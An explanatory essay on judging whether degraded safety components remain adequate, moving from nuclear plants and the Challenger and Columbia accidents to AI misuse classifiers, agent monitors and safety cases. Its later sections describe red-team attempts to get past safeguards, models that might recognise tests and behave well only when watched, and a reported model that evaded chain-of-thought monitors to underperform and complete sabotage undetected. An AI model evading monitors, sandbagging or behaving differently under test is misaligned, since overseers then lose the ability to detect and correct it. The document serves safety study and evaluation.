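A test of the whole deadman might have missed the faults too, because it would pass if any one of the four computers completed the sequence. If each computer's subsystem had a 20 per cent chance of being dead, independently of the others, all four would be dead and the test would fail only about once in 600 tests. After a pass, there would still be a 59 per cent chance that at least one was dead. The manufacturer's factory procedure tested each computer separately and would have exposed the wiring faults.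 In 2014 the board warned that the industry's new standard still allowed the combined test, so another preventer with the same defects could pass.

### When judging one component at a time is enough

Judging components individually has practical advantages. One licensed senior operator on shift makes each decision and is responsible for it. A joint assessment may need specialists in pumps, batteries and structures, and the plant cannot leave a doubtful pump in service while they confer. Separate decisions also let the crew declare one component inoperable without first resolving every other open question.

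The method is sound if the safety analysts set each limit assuming that all the other components are at their limits. For the gas detectors, they would have calculated the joint miss rate with both at 10 per cent, allowed for shared causes and accepted the resulting 1.8 per cent. The detectors could then decline to their limits in any order, or together, without invalidating the analysis. But staying within the limits would not be enough if the analysts had assumed that one detector would always perform as new, or if dust had raised the portion of misses due to shared causes beyond what they allowed for.

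Conservative limits also leave some uncertainty in each verdict. Suppose a safety function needs ten weakened components, and each has a 96 per cent chance of working. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten work is 66 per cent. A shared cause of failure would raise that figure, because the failures would tend to happen in the same accidents instead of in different ones. A shared cause has the opposite effect on redundant detectors, so engineers need to know whether the function requires every component or only one.

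Checking every combination is impractical. Twenty open defects make 190 pairs, not counting larger groups. Plants can concentrate on defects that affect the same safety function, draw on the same reserve or may have the same cause. They can usually assess a worn cooling pump and a corroded support in an unrelated system separately, but they should assess two degraded pumps together if both received the same grease.

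## How organisations come to accept shrinking margins

A safety margin can shrink over years through a series of decisions that each look reasonable to the people making them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*. She developed the idea while studying why NASA kept launching the space shuttle after hot gas had eroded its O-rings, the kind of damage that eventually destroyed Challenger.

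### Vaughan's study of Challenger

Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, looks back on her research into the Challenger accident, published as a book in 1996. She had expected to find misconduct, because the presidential commission had reported that managers broke rules to keep to the launch schedule. She examined the three most controversial alleged violations and found that the managers had followed NASA's rules.

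In 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the booster rockets after extensive O-ring damage. A manager then waived it before every flight up to the Challenger accident. A NASA waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review and justified an exception, but members of the commission that investigated the accident took "waive" to mean "ignore".

Vaughan reconstructed the decisions about the space shuttle's boosters from 1977 to 1985 and found a repeating sequence. Engineers discovered damage after a flight, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The first such decision set a numerical standard, and it became a precedent after a successful flight. Over the years, managers and engineers together accepted increasing erosion of the boosters' O-rings. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch the evening before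 had written the earlier analyses themselves.

The worn cooling pump shows how a moving baseline can hide a decline. It delivered 620 gallons a minute when new and must deliver at least 500. If engineers accept any reading within 20 gallons of the last accepted one, the pump can lose its whole margin in six tests without an unusual result. Comparing each reading with 500 would prevent this. The O-rings had no equivalent figure, because their designers had not expected any erosion.

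NASA's reviewers did not stop the process, partly because of how the information reached them. After a repair, several flights without damage suggested the problem was solved, and once damage became frequent, it seemed routine. Launch reviews began with thick packs of charts and day-long arguments, but the top level received two pages and spent ten minutes on them. Outside safety inspectors visited infrequently and relied on NASA's engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

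### Rasmussen's model of drift

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gives a more general account, picturing work as a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unacceptably low safety. Managers press for efficiency and staff look for ways to save effort, and both pressures move everyday practice towards the safety boundary. Safety campaigns push it back.

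Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987, added equipment, overloaded lorries and excess passengers had reduced its stability. Time pressure and a transfer to a different port had also affected how the crew docked. People in separate departments and companies had made the decisions behind these changes, and none of them could see the state of all the ship's defences.

Vaughan and Rasmussen disagree about the role of rules. According to Rasmussen, people almost never follow rules exactly, even in nuclear plants, because the people who write them cannot foresee every local condition. After an accident, investigators can therefore always find someone who broke a rule. Vaughan found that people at NASA followed the rules, and that the review process itself approved the growing damage. An auditor looking for violations would find many in the organisations Rasmussen describes, most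 of them harmless, but could miss the problem Vaughan describes.

They agree that cost and schedule are important. A booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings, because an expensive booster sank if a parachute failed. O-ring erosion had no serious economic consequences.

### How the burden of proof reverses

Engineers may have to prove that a degraded component will fail, even though an operability judgement requires evidence that it will work. The booster project's chief engineer told Vaughan that a redesign took time and money, so people who wanted one had to show "a technical issue that is unsafe to fly".

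Who has to prove their case matters most when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose engineers can say only that a damaged part has between a 1 and a 30 per cent chance of failing in an accident. They cannot show that it is safe or that it will fail. The plant stops using the part if the operator has to prove it is safe, but keeps using it if the engineers have to prove it is dangerous. In the second case, managers also have little reason to pay for a test that might settle the question.

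Once an organisation has accepted a defect, anyone who objects has to explain why the earlier decision was wrong. The burden of proof can shift to objectors in this way without anyone deciding that it should. In American nuclear plants, the presumption of operability puts a similar burden on inspectors, but only while the presumption holds.

### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit its left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing the crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces how NASA had come to accept foam strikes.

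The space shuttle's original specification prohibited the external tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle. It required the heat shield to withstand impacts of no more than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a small coin dropped from a height of one foot. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many heat-shield tiles that NASA replaced more than 300. In 1983 foam came off the left bipod ramp, a wedge of insulation near the front of the tank. NASA repaired the shuttle and closed the case without correcting the cause of the foam loss.

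By 1990 NASA staff were calling foam damage a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work between flights. After the ramp lost foam again in 1992, one NASA office called the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another said it was not a safety issue. The two offices' labels mean different things, because accepting a risk requires admitting that it exists.

The ramp lost foam again in October 2002. NASA had treated every earlier loss it knew of there as an anomaly, which staff had to resolve or show to be safe before the next flight. This time managers only asked for a report on the cause, due after the next planned launch. They then postponed the due date until after Columbia's return. The board later found that the left ramp had lost foam on about 10 per cent of flights. At that rate, the chance of another loss in the two flights before the report was due was 19 per cent.

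The case for flying relied heavily on past success. According to a briefing slide, foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, including three in which the ramp was known to have lost foam. Only those three flights showed what happened when the ramp lost a large piece. Even if each such loss had a 50 per cent chance of destroying the shuttle, three in a row would end safely one time in eight. The slide was also wrong that the ramp's design had not changed.

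NASA staff spotted the foam strike on Columbia the day after launch. That afternoon, before any analysis had started, managers concluded that it was not a safety problem.

Engineers then estimated the damage with Crater, a formula for how deeply debris penetrates the tiles. Researchers had tested it on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, but the foam was about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles themselves. The engineers discounted this prediction, partly because the formula had overestimated damage in the small tests and partly because it did not account for the tiles' denser lower layer. But the formula may not overestimate damage from a piece 400 times larger than those tested.

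For the hard panels on the wing's leading edge, the engineers used a similar formula based on tests with ice. It predicted that debris striking at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel, and in one of their scenarios the foam struck at 21 degrees. They judged that the panel would survive because foam is less dense than ice, but did no further analysis to check.

The engineers knew they needed to see the wing, and NASA staff made three requests for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. A launch manager contacted the Defense Department, which began looking for suitable cameras. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had the effort stopped. Managers asked who had a "mandatory" need for the pictures, but without them the engineers could not prove that the wing was dangerously damaged. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that managers had reversed the usual burden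 of proof.

The Columbia accident fits parts of both theories. Each safe return strengthened the case for the next flight, as Vaughan would expect. NASA also broke its own rules, which fits Rasmussen's account. It never met its debris requirements, and the mission management team met five times in 16 days although the rules required daily meetings. Managers were also trying to launch a section of the space station by 19 February 2004, and NASA headquarters had sent them a screen saver counting down to that date.

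### Signs a reviewer can check

Some of these problems leave traces in the documents that support a judgement.

| Sign in the file | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A limit revised after the damage reached it | Hunterston B's limit rose from 700 to 1,331 cracked bricks | Whether new evidence supports the higher limit |
| Past survival cited as proof | The slide counted 112 shuttle flights | How many flights had the same damage |
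| Repeated extensions | NASA postponed its report on the 2002 foam loss | What new evidence justified the delay |
| An analysis begun after the decision | Managers dismissed the Columbia strike on the day staff found it | Whether the verdict is dated before the calculation |
| No repair date | NASA accepted the 1992 foam damage as a flight risk | Who must fix the cause, and by when |

A sign can have a good explanation, as at Hunterston B, where EDF had analysed a more heavily damaged core before the limit rose.

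A file can also leave out the problem. The mission management team discussed the foam strike on 24 January, but the official minutes did not mention it. A reviewer should therefore compare summaries with the engineers' working papers and ask the engineers what information they wanted but did not get.

### The hindsight objection

All these examples come from organisations that later had an accident or attracted a regulator's scrutiny. Suppose one judgement in 1,000 ends in an accident, and a warning sign appears in the files for 90 per cent of those judgements and 20 per cent of the others. A judgement with the sign in its file then has about a 1 in 220 chance of ending in an accident. That is a reason to look more closely, although an accident remains unlikely. Accident investigations cannot supply the 20 per cent figure, because they do not sample the files of organisations that had no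 accident.

The absence of an accident is weak evidence that a judgement was right. An emergency pump may be unable to do its job for years without anyone finding out, because no pipe breaks. Stopping also creates problems. A reactor shutdown strains other systems, and a long delay to the shuttle flight before Columbia's would have kept a space station crew in orbit beyond its 180-day limit.

Hindsight can also distort the evidence. According to Vaughan, the Challenger commission reported that a NASA technician had called the booster design "unacceptable" in a 1977 memo. He had actually written that making no change was unacceptable, and had listed changes that would fix the design. He later joined the team that made them.

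The fairest criticisms therefore rely on what people knew at the time. Ham had attended the review that accepted the October foam loss. Five days after Columbia's launch, she wrote in an email that the rationale for flying "was lousy then and still is". When debris hit another shuttle in 1988, mission control asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. Columbia had no arm on its last flight, but pictures from the Defense Department would have cost far less than grounding the fleet.

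### How often judgements are wrong

A random sample of operability judgements, including those that no accident ever tested, would give a better measure than accident reports. NRC inspectors review some of these judgements every year but need not choose them at random. In July 2026 the NRC cut the minimum number of reviews at a single-reactor site from 15 a year to 13, without changing the hours allowed.

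A single site's reviews cannot establish a low error rate. If a fifth of all judgements were wrong, an inspector who checked 13 at random would still find no errors about one time in 18. Pooling results across the country would give a much better estimate, provided inspectors recorded every error.

Under the NRC's *Examples of Minor Issues* (2023), plants must correct minor violations, but inspectors do not usually document them in their reports. The NRC said in 2019 that it had no performance indicators for the aspects of safety that inspectors cover in these reviews.

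To calculate an error rate, researchers would need the total number of judgements, a random sample of them and a consistent definition of "wrong". They would also have to count sound components that operators declared inoperable, because a regulator that counted only unsafe approvals would miss the drawbacks of excessive caution.

### Independent review and dissent

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority to control technical requirements and any waivers of them. This would stop programme managers from relaxing requirements in order to protect their own schedules. NASA later set up technical authorities outside programme management and a formal procedure for dissent.

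The safety record since then is weak evidence that these changes worked. The shuttle flew 22 more times without a loss, but NASA had previously lost two shuttles in 113 flights. At that rate, there was about a two-thirds chance of 22 safe flights even if nothing had improved. NASA also removed the foam ramps and began inspecting the heat shield in orbit, so the record doesn't show how much independent review contributed.

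Having a separate safety office did not prevent the Columbia accident. NASA's headquarters safety office had estimated a 99 per cent chance that the ramp would not lose foam on the next flight, but its calculation left out three known losses. NASA's head of safety questioned the case for flying, and the review changed the label from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk", but the shuttle still flew with no change to the tank.

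A formal dissent procedure depends on engineers being willing to use it. Members of the Columbia team told investigators they had feared ridicule if they spoke up. By 27 January, a group of engineers had agreed there was no safety problem, although most still wanted pictures of the wing. If a procedure had covered only disagreement with that conclusion, they might have registered no dissent.

Regulators can challenge a judgement, as the British regulator did at Hunterston B, but they often depend on the operator or manufacturer for information. At Davis-Besse and before the crash of UPS Flight 2976, regulators made decisions without knowing about important damage.

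The Columbia board also recommended that every shuttle be photographed in orbit as a standard requirement. Engineers would then have this evidence without first having to convince managers that something was wrong.

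## Applying the test to an AI safety layer

AI companies put several protections, or safety layers, around their models. A *misuse classifier* is a separate model that reads requests and answers and blocks the harmful ones. A *monitor* watches an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, and flags harmful actions. Human reviewers decide what to do about the cases that either one flags. A company that finds one of these layers degraded, meaning weaker than it intended, has to decide whether to keep relying on it, as the plant did with its worn pump.

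The terms of an operability judgement translate fairly directly. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Misuse classifier | Monitor of an AI agent | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety function | Block harmful requests and answers | Flag harmful actions in time to stop them | Decide correctly on flagged cases |
| Demand | Catch 95% of harmful cases | Catch 90%, within 10 seconds | Decide on 40 alerts an hour, each within 30 minutes |
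| Capacity | Catch rate in tests | Catch rate and delay in tests | 48 alerts an hour |
| Mission time | As long as the model is on offer | The whole task, perhaps days | Every hour in which alerts arrive |
| Support systems | Software that sends all traffic through it | Complete logs and a way to pause the agent | Trained staff with authority to act |

The *catch rate*, the share of harmful cases that a layer detects or blocks, depends on its settings. A classifier that blocked everything would catch 100 per cent of harmful requests, but nobody could use the model behind it. Staff therefore choose a setting that lets most harmless requests through. If they loosen it after customers complain, the catch rate falls although the classifier itself has not changed. Timing also matters for a monitor, because one that flags a deleted database ten minutes later has detected the harm without preventing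 it.

One layer can also add to another's workload. Suppose the company makes its classifier stricter to compensate for a weakness, and alerts rise from 40 an hour to 60. The reviewers can handle 48, so their backlog grows by 12 an hour. After two hours 24 alerts are waiting, which is half an hour's work. From then on new alerts miss the deadline, so the compensatory measure for the classifier has made human review inoperable.

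### Why margin needs a stated requirement

Suppose tests show that a classifier's catch rate has fallen from 99 to 97 per cent. The classifier is degraded, but nobody can tell whether it is still operable, or how much margin it has left, without a stated catch rate that safety requires. Reactor operators take their requirements from a licence and a safety analysis, but an AI company usually has to work out its own. It can do this in a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

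The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sees this as the main obstacle to using test results. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* asks what developers should measure and what threshold on that measure corresponds to a given level of risk. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes "appropriate safety margins" in its 2025 outline of a company safety framework. A company can measure such a margin only against a required level of performance.

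The safety factor also depends on which quantity the company compares. If the requirement is 95 per cent, a classifier that catches 97 per cent of harmful cases has a safety factor of 1.02 on its catch rate. On its miss rate the factor is 1.67, because it misses 3 per cent and is allowed to miss 5 per cent. The second figure is more informative because the harm comes from the misses. If the catch rate falls from 97 to 95 per cent, two-thirds more harmful cases get through.

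### The AISI example safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could derive a requirement. Its top-level claim is that an AI assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the expected harm from misuse above a threshold, T, which the developer could state in deaths or financial losses a year. The developer has to guard against novices with little expertise and less than $30,000, who would need to work on a harmful project for more than two weeks to have any chance of success.

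The developer first hires a *red team* to try to defeat the safeguards. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and the red team tries to get useful answers to them. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent. The developer tests some protections separately. In the main test, for example, it does not ban red-team accounts. Instead, it tells members when it would have banned them and adds the time replacing an account would take.

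The next step turns time into risk. Clymer and colleagues calculate the expected harm a year as:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f(t)* describes how much time people are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is their chance of success after spending time *t*. Safeguards change only *p(t)*. If someone makes *r* requests at a rate of *Q* a day, and needs an extra time *E(r)* to get past the safeguards, then:

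p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

The person reaches the same chance of success later, and by then many people will have given up. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant and compares the difference with T.

Suppose there are ten attempts a year, and everyone who finishes the work has a 10 per cent chance of success. With an unprotected assistant the work takes 20 days, and half of those who start would persist that long, so there are 0.5 successes a year. The red team's results imply that safeguards add 60 days. Only 5 per cent would persist for 80 days, which cuts successes to 0.05 a year. If there would be 0.02 successes a year without any assistant, the safeguarded assistant adds 0.03 a year.

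If T allows an increase of 0.05, up to 7 per cent of people could finish without exceeding it. Suppose 7 per cent would persist for 70 days. The safeguards then have to add at least 50 days, which is the demand. They add 60, which is the capacity, so the margin is ten days.

This calculation includes the probability that someone tries to misuse the model. Engineers may not use that kind of probability in an operability determination, but there is no conflict as long as the developer uses it only to set the demand. If later tests show that the safeguards add just 40 days, the developer cannot justify continuing to rely on them by arguing that attempts are rare, because the 50-day requirement already accounts for that.

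### Response time as margin

Clymer and colleagues also treat time as margin. In their example, the developer keeps testing after release and commits to fixing a dangerous weakness within a month, by improving the safeguards or restricting access. To check whether a month is short enough, they simulated the worst case, in which someone finds a method that defeats every safeguard at once. Risk took three months to exceed the threshold because novices still needed time to do the work, which leaves a margin of two months.

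Like the time allowed for opening a valve by hand, this reserve may be smaller than it looks. Clymer and colleagues call the month "an arbitrary stand-in" for what a developer could really achieve, and the three months depend on invented parameters. If the harm took only a few days to carry out, a month would be far too slow. They leave such fast harms as an open problem.

The paper calls its risk calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and accepts that some of its assumptions are false. A developer can compensate by choosing cautious values, but too much caution would burden companies needlessly with tests that keep raising false alarms.

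### Twelve misses or fourteen

Suppose a safety case requires a catch rate of 95 per cent. After an update, staff test the classifier on 400 harmful cases it has not seen before, and it misses 12. They then test it on another 400 new cases, and it misses 14. The measured catch rates are 97.0 and 96.5 per cent, both above the requirement.

The 400 cases are only a sample, though, and a classifier that is not good enough may get an easy one. To allow for this, staff can ask how often a classifier that catches exactly 95 per cent would do at least this well by luck. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of *m* misses or fewer is:

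P(X ≤ m) = Σ C(400, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁴⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to m

If the chance is below 5 per cent, the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on the catch rate is above the requirement.

| Misses in 400 | Measured catch rate | Chance of doing this well if the true rate is 95% | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 97.0% | 3.6% | 95.2% |
| 13 | 96.75% | 6.1% | 94.9% |
| 14 | 96.5% | 9.9% | 94.6% |

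The first run passes and the second fails, but this is not good evidence that the classifier got worse, because a difference of two misses could easily arise by chance. Even a classifier with a true catch rate of 97 per cent would miss 12 or fewer in only about 58 per cent of runs.

If staff planned both runs in advance and did not change the classifier between them, they can combine the results. The classifier missed 26 of 800 cases across the two runs, which gives a lower bound of 95.5 per cent on its catch rate, so it passes. As with a failed pump test, staff may not keep repeating the run until they get a pass. With five tries, a classifier that catches exactly 95 per cent of cases would have about a 17 per cent chance of passing at least once, compared with 3.6 per cent for a single try.

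If staff had only the second run, they would lack good evidence that the classifier meets its requirement, but they would not have shown that it falls short. Under a yes-or-no rule like the nuclear one, the classifier would count as inoperable until they had more evidence. The 95 per cent confidence level is a convention.

### Users who look for the weak spot

The binomial calculation accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that harmful requests arrive as a random sample, but people who want harmful answers look for requests that work.

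Suppose the 400 cases fall into 20 categories of 20, and all 12 misses are in one category. The classifier catches 97 per cent of cases overall but only 40 per cent in that category, and a user who discovers this can keep making requests there. That user can also tell thousands of people about the weak category, whereas a pit in one corroded vessel does not weaken the others.

The developer could require 95 per cent in every category, but that takes much more testing. If the classifier catches all 20 cases in a category, the lower bound is only 86 per cent. Showing 95 per cent with the same confidence takes at least 59 cases without a miss in each category, or 1,180 across the 20 categories.

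Users can also try repeatedly. If a classifier misses 3 per cent of requests at random, someone who makes 23 attempts has an even chance of getting at least one through. If the company closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to 14 per cent. The classifier's usefulness therefore depends on account checks and bans, which belong among its support systems.

A more basic difference from machinery is that the size of a defect is a poor guide to the loss it causes. The cooling pump wore steadily enough for engineers to work out when it would need repair. A classifier may catch 97 per cent of cases for months and then almost none of the requests from people who have learned a general way round it. Because it does not wear, engineers have no rate of defect growth from which to calculate an inspection date, which is why the simulation by Clymer and colleagues starts from a sudden and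 complete failure.

Nuclear plants face adversaries too, and American regulators do not apply the ordinary operability test to fences, cameras and alarms. The federal rule on protecting reactors against sabotage, available in the eCFR, requires a plant with degraded security equipment to put measures in place that give protection equivalent to what the equipment provided, even if what remains might be enough. The plant must also test each intrusion alarm at least every seven days and continuously staff two alarm stations, which must be designed so that no single act within the threat the plant must defend against can disable both.

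Equivalence is expensive. Yadav (2026), in *Methodology for Risk Informed Assessment of Physical Security Compensatory Measures*, reports that one facility can have more than 2,000 hours of degraded or inoperable security equipment a year, and that plants traditionally respond by posting guards at once. Yadav, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, proposes simulating attacks with the equipment working and with it impaired. The plant would then act immediately, within 36 hours or within 72 hours, depending on how effective the defences still are and how much effectiveness they have lost. This brings margin back into security, but only to decide how soon to act. Yadav has tried the method on a hypothetical plant, and a pilot with real plant data is still to come.

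### Tests that differ from use

A test set can also differ from the requests that users send. Suppose a fifth of real harmful requests are in languages missing from the 400 cases, and the classifier catches 80 per cent of those requests. Its overall catch rate in use is then 93.6 per cent, which is below the requirement. Adding more test cases like the existing ones would not change this. Clymer and colleagues explicitly claim in their safety case that the test requests are representative, and they base this claim on expert judgement.

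Clymer and colleagues also claim that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. A pump test needs no such claim, because a pump cannot recognise a test. An AI model might recognise one and behave well only while it is being examined. Clymer and colleagues consider this unlikely for the harm in their example, because a model is unlikely to have goals that helping novices would serve, and because language models did not appear able to pretend reliably enough to pass safety testing. The second reason describes the models of early 2025, so a developer has to check it again for each new model.

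The claim matters more for a monitor than for a misuse classifier, because the agent being monitored may itself be the adversary, while the classifier's likely adversary is the chatbot's user. A developer can plant harmful actions in test runs and count how many the monitor flags. But if the agent would choose its own harmful actions to avoid detection, the planted ones may be easier to catch, which would make the measured catch rate too high.

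### A requirement that rises

The cooling pump must deliver 500 gallons a minute because the reactor needs that much, and the reactor does not become more powerful by itself. AI companies, however, replace their models often, and a more capable model needs stronger protection. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. The classifier doesn't need to block anything for such a model. Once a model has dangerous capabilities, the developer must show that explicit protections prevent their misuse.

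In the earlier example, suppose a new model doubles the chance of success, from 10 to 20 per cent, for anyone who finishes the work. The safeguards perform as they did in the last test, adding 60 days and deterring all but 5 per cent of people. The expected number of successes rises from 0.05 to 0.10, so the assistant now adds 0.08 a year, which exceeds the limit of 0.05. The safeguards are therefore no longer adequate, and would have to deter all but 3.5 per cent of people to meet the limit.

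A company that tests only its safeguards would not notice if a change to the model altered how strong those safeguards need to be. Whenever it changes the model, it also has to repeat the tests of the model's dangerous capabilities and recalculate the requirement.

### More tests, quicker repairs and other layers

Measurement is still useful, and developers have answers to each of these problems. One is continuous testing. Signatories to the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, recognise the importance of continuously assessing how well their protections work. In the example safety case, the red team keeps searching for weaknesses after release, with months to work and access to any methods circulating among users.

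A developer who tests often needs a rule for combining the results. If the developer runs 400 cases every week, a classifier with a true catch rate of 97 per cent will fail the test about four weeks in ten. Pooling four weeks gives 1,600 cases, and the same classifier would pass about 99 times in 100. But an average over four weeks can hide a sudden fall in the last one. A sensible developer would use the pooled result to judge small changes and treat a very bad week as a failure straight away. After an update, the old results no longer count because they describe a different classifier.

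Developers can also repair a classifier much faster than engineers can replace a pump. Clymer and colleagues suppose the developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered weaknesses. Quick repair shortens the time attackers can use a weakness, and is the best reply to the objection that failures are sudden, but it helps only with weaknesses the developer has discovered. There is also a risk that the classifier learns to handle the test requests specifically. In the example, the developer trains on the red team's requests only through this routine patching, so that the results still show how the safeguards cope with unfamiliar requests.

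The traditional answer to a component that nobody can fully trust is to add more layers. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have long worked on software for critical systems such as flight control, write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that if engineers can give only weak assurance for one component, the design must generally include another that compensates. How much a second layer helps depends on how many misses it shares with the first, as with the two gas detectors, and an adversary will look for the shared ones. A classifier and a human reviewer who sees only what the classifier flags are not independent layers, because the reviewer never sees what the classifier missed.

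### How cryptographers retired SHA-1

Cryptographers have judged weakened protections against adversaries for decades, and they act before the margin is gone. SHA-1, published in 1995, is a *hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Digital signatures depend on it being practically impossible to find a *collision*, which is two files with the same fingerprint. Otherwise someone could get a signature on a harmless document and attach it to another.

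A SHA-1 fingerprint has 160 bits, so finding a collision by trial and error should take about 2⁸⁰ calculations. In 2005 researchers announced an attack that needed far fewer, though still too many for anyone to carry out. In March 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology still told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical, and by the end of 2010 at the latest (NIST, 2022).

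Many companies were slower, and according to Stevens's *First Collision for Full SHA 1*, a main reason was that an actual collision had seemed impractical for 11 years. The researchers produced one in 2017 with the equivalent of about 2⁶³ calculations, roughly 120,000 times fewer than trial and error would need. Tom's Hardware's *New 'Shambles' Attack Against SHA-1 Shows It’s Finally Time to Ditch It* puts the price at $110,000 in rented computing, much less than people had expected.

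The attack had shown that SHA-1's structure was weaker than its designers intended, and nobody could predict how much further other researchers would get. An engineer who looked only at the remaining margin in 2006 would have missed this, because nobody could yet forge a signature. The agency responded by setting a deadline more than four years away, which gave users time to change over. The first collision came more than six years after that deadline.

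The withdrawal also depended on how SHA-1 was used. Agencies could still use it to check old signatures and generate random numbers, among other purposes. In operability terms, SHA-1 was inoperable for one safety function but operable for others. As attacks on the other uses became more severe, NIST decided to end those too, by 31 December 2030.

The comparison has limits. A better hash function, SHA-2, was already available in 2006, while the replacement for a weak classifier is usually another classifier with unknown weaknesses. Cryptographers can also estimate the cost of an attack from the price of computing, whereas an AI developer has to infer it from how long a red team took to get past the classifier. And every classifier misses something, so a developer that retired any classifier with a known flaw would have none left. A developer could still apply the distinction behind the SHA-1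 decision by fixing isolated misses as routine repairs, but setting a deadline to replace the classifier once there is a general, repeatable way around it, even if few people could yet use it.

### Objections from safety engineers

Some specialists in safety cases think that AI researchers use the term without following enough of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, review the safety cases that researchers have sketched for the most capable models. They mainly object that these cases start too late. The typical argument is that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that tests such as firing birds at the engines are only one part of the evidence.

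They also find that the AI field lacks *derived safety requirements*, the specific obligations that engineers in other industries take from regulations and standards. A car maker can look up what an international standard requires of a braking system, but a developer that requires 95 per cent of its classifier has no such source for that demand. A company under pressure to release a model may settle on a figure that its classifier can already reach. Calculating the figure from a risk threshold, as Clymer and colleagues do, makes this harder, but the company still chooses the threshold and most of the inputs.

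Bloomfield and Rushby support this emphasis with aviation's record, writing that no modern aircraft accident has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. The accidents came from wrong or incomplete requirements, as in the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where engineers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. If AI is similar, measuring the catch rate precisely matters less than whether 95 per cent was the right figure. They also objected that the company and government frameworks they had examined by late 2024 relied on weak assurance, such as red teaming, and on adjusting the model itself instead of adding independent protection.

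Researchers at the University of York, where Feakins and his co-authors work, have looked for more exact replacements for common terms. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) announces a study of whether AI "guardrails" are too simple an idea, and presents safety engineering as a source of more specific and detailed controls. A road guardrail has a stated job, such as stopping a car of a certain weight at a certain speed, but when applied to AI the word doesn't specify what a protection must stop or how reliably. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose arguing for the safety of the whole system in its setting instead of the model alone.

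The AISI example meets some of these objections. It has a numerical threshold, an explicit chain of claims, and tests that continue after release. Clymer and colleagues likewise describe a safety case as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification". The example gives little attention to development, including whether the developer could have kept the dangerous knowledge out of the model's training data, which would have reduced the demand on every layer.

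Feakins and colleagues concede that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work for models whose behaviour is so hard to predict. They also discuss an objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, gathered throughout development. Greenblatt's worry still has some force when a company has already announced a release date, because its staff then have a conclusion to defend before the test results arrive.

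## How AI developers have judged weakened safeguards

In 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed several safeguards that had weakened or had never worked as the companies assumed. In some cases they kept working and explained why they thought the remaining protection was enough, and in others they stopped until they had restored the safeguard. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, and outsiders have checked only parts of it.

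### Reasoning that became harder to monitor

Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they act or answer. Developers run monitors that read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argued that reading the reasoning can work far better than watching only what a model does and says. In another post, OpenAI wrote that models' reasoning was generally "easy to monitor", but warned that a model able to disguise its reasoning could look safer in tests than it was.

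OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its written reasoning better and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. Forkast puts Astra's score for this control at 60.9 per cent, up from 16.1 per cent for Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests, and sometimes complete sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

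OpenAI measures monitorability with a score called g-mean², and *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides code for calculating it. The score is the share of misbehaviour that a monitor flags, multiplied by the share of harmless cases that it lets pass. A monitor that flags 95 per cent of misbehaviour and passes 80 per cent of harmless cases scores 0.76, and so does one that flags 80 per cent and passes 95. If safety required a catch rate of 90 per cent, only the first would be good enough. The score can therefore show that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, but not whether the monitoring is still adequate. OpenAI would need a required catch rate to judge that, and it gives none in the overview.

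The monitoring became weaker when OpenAI probably needed it to be stronger. Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. With the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

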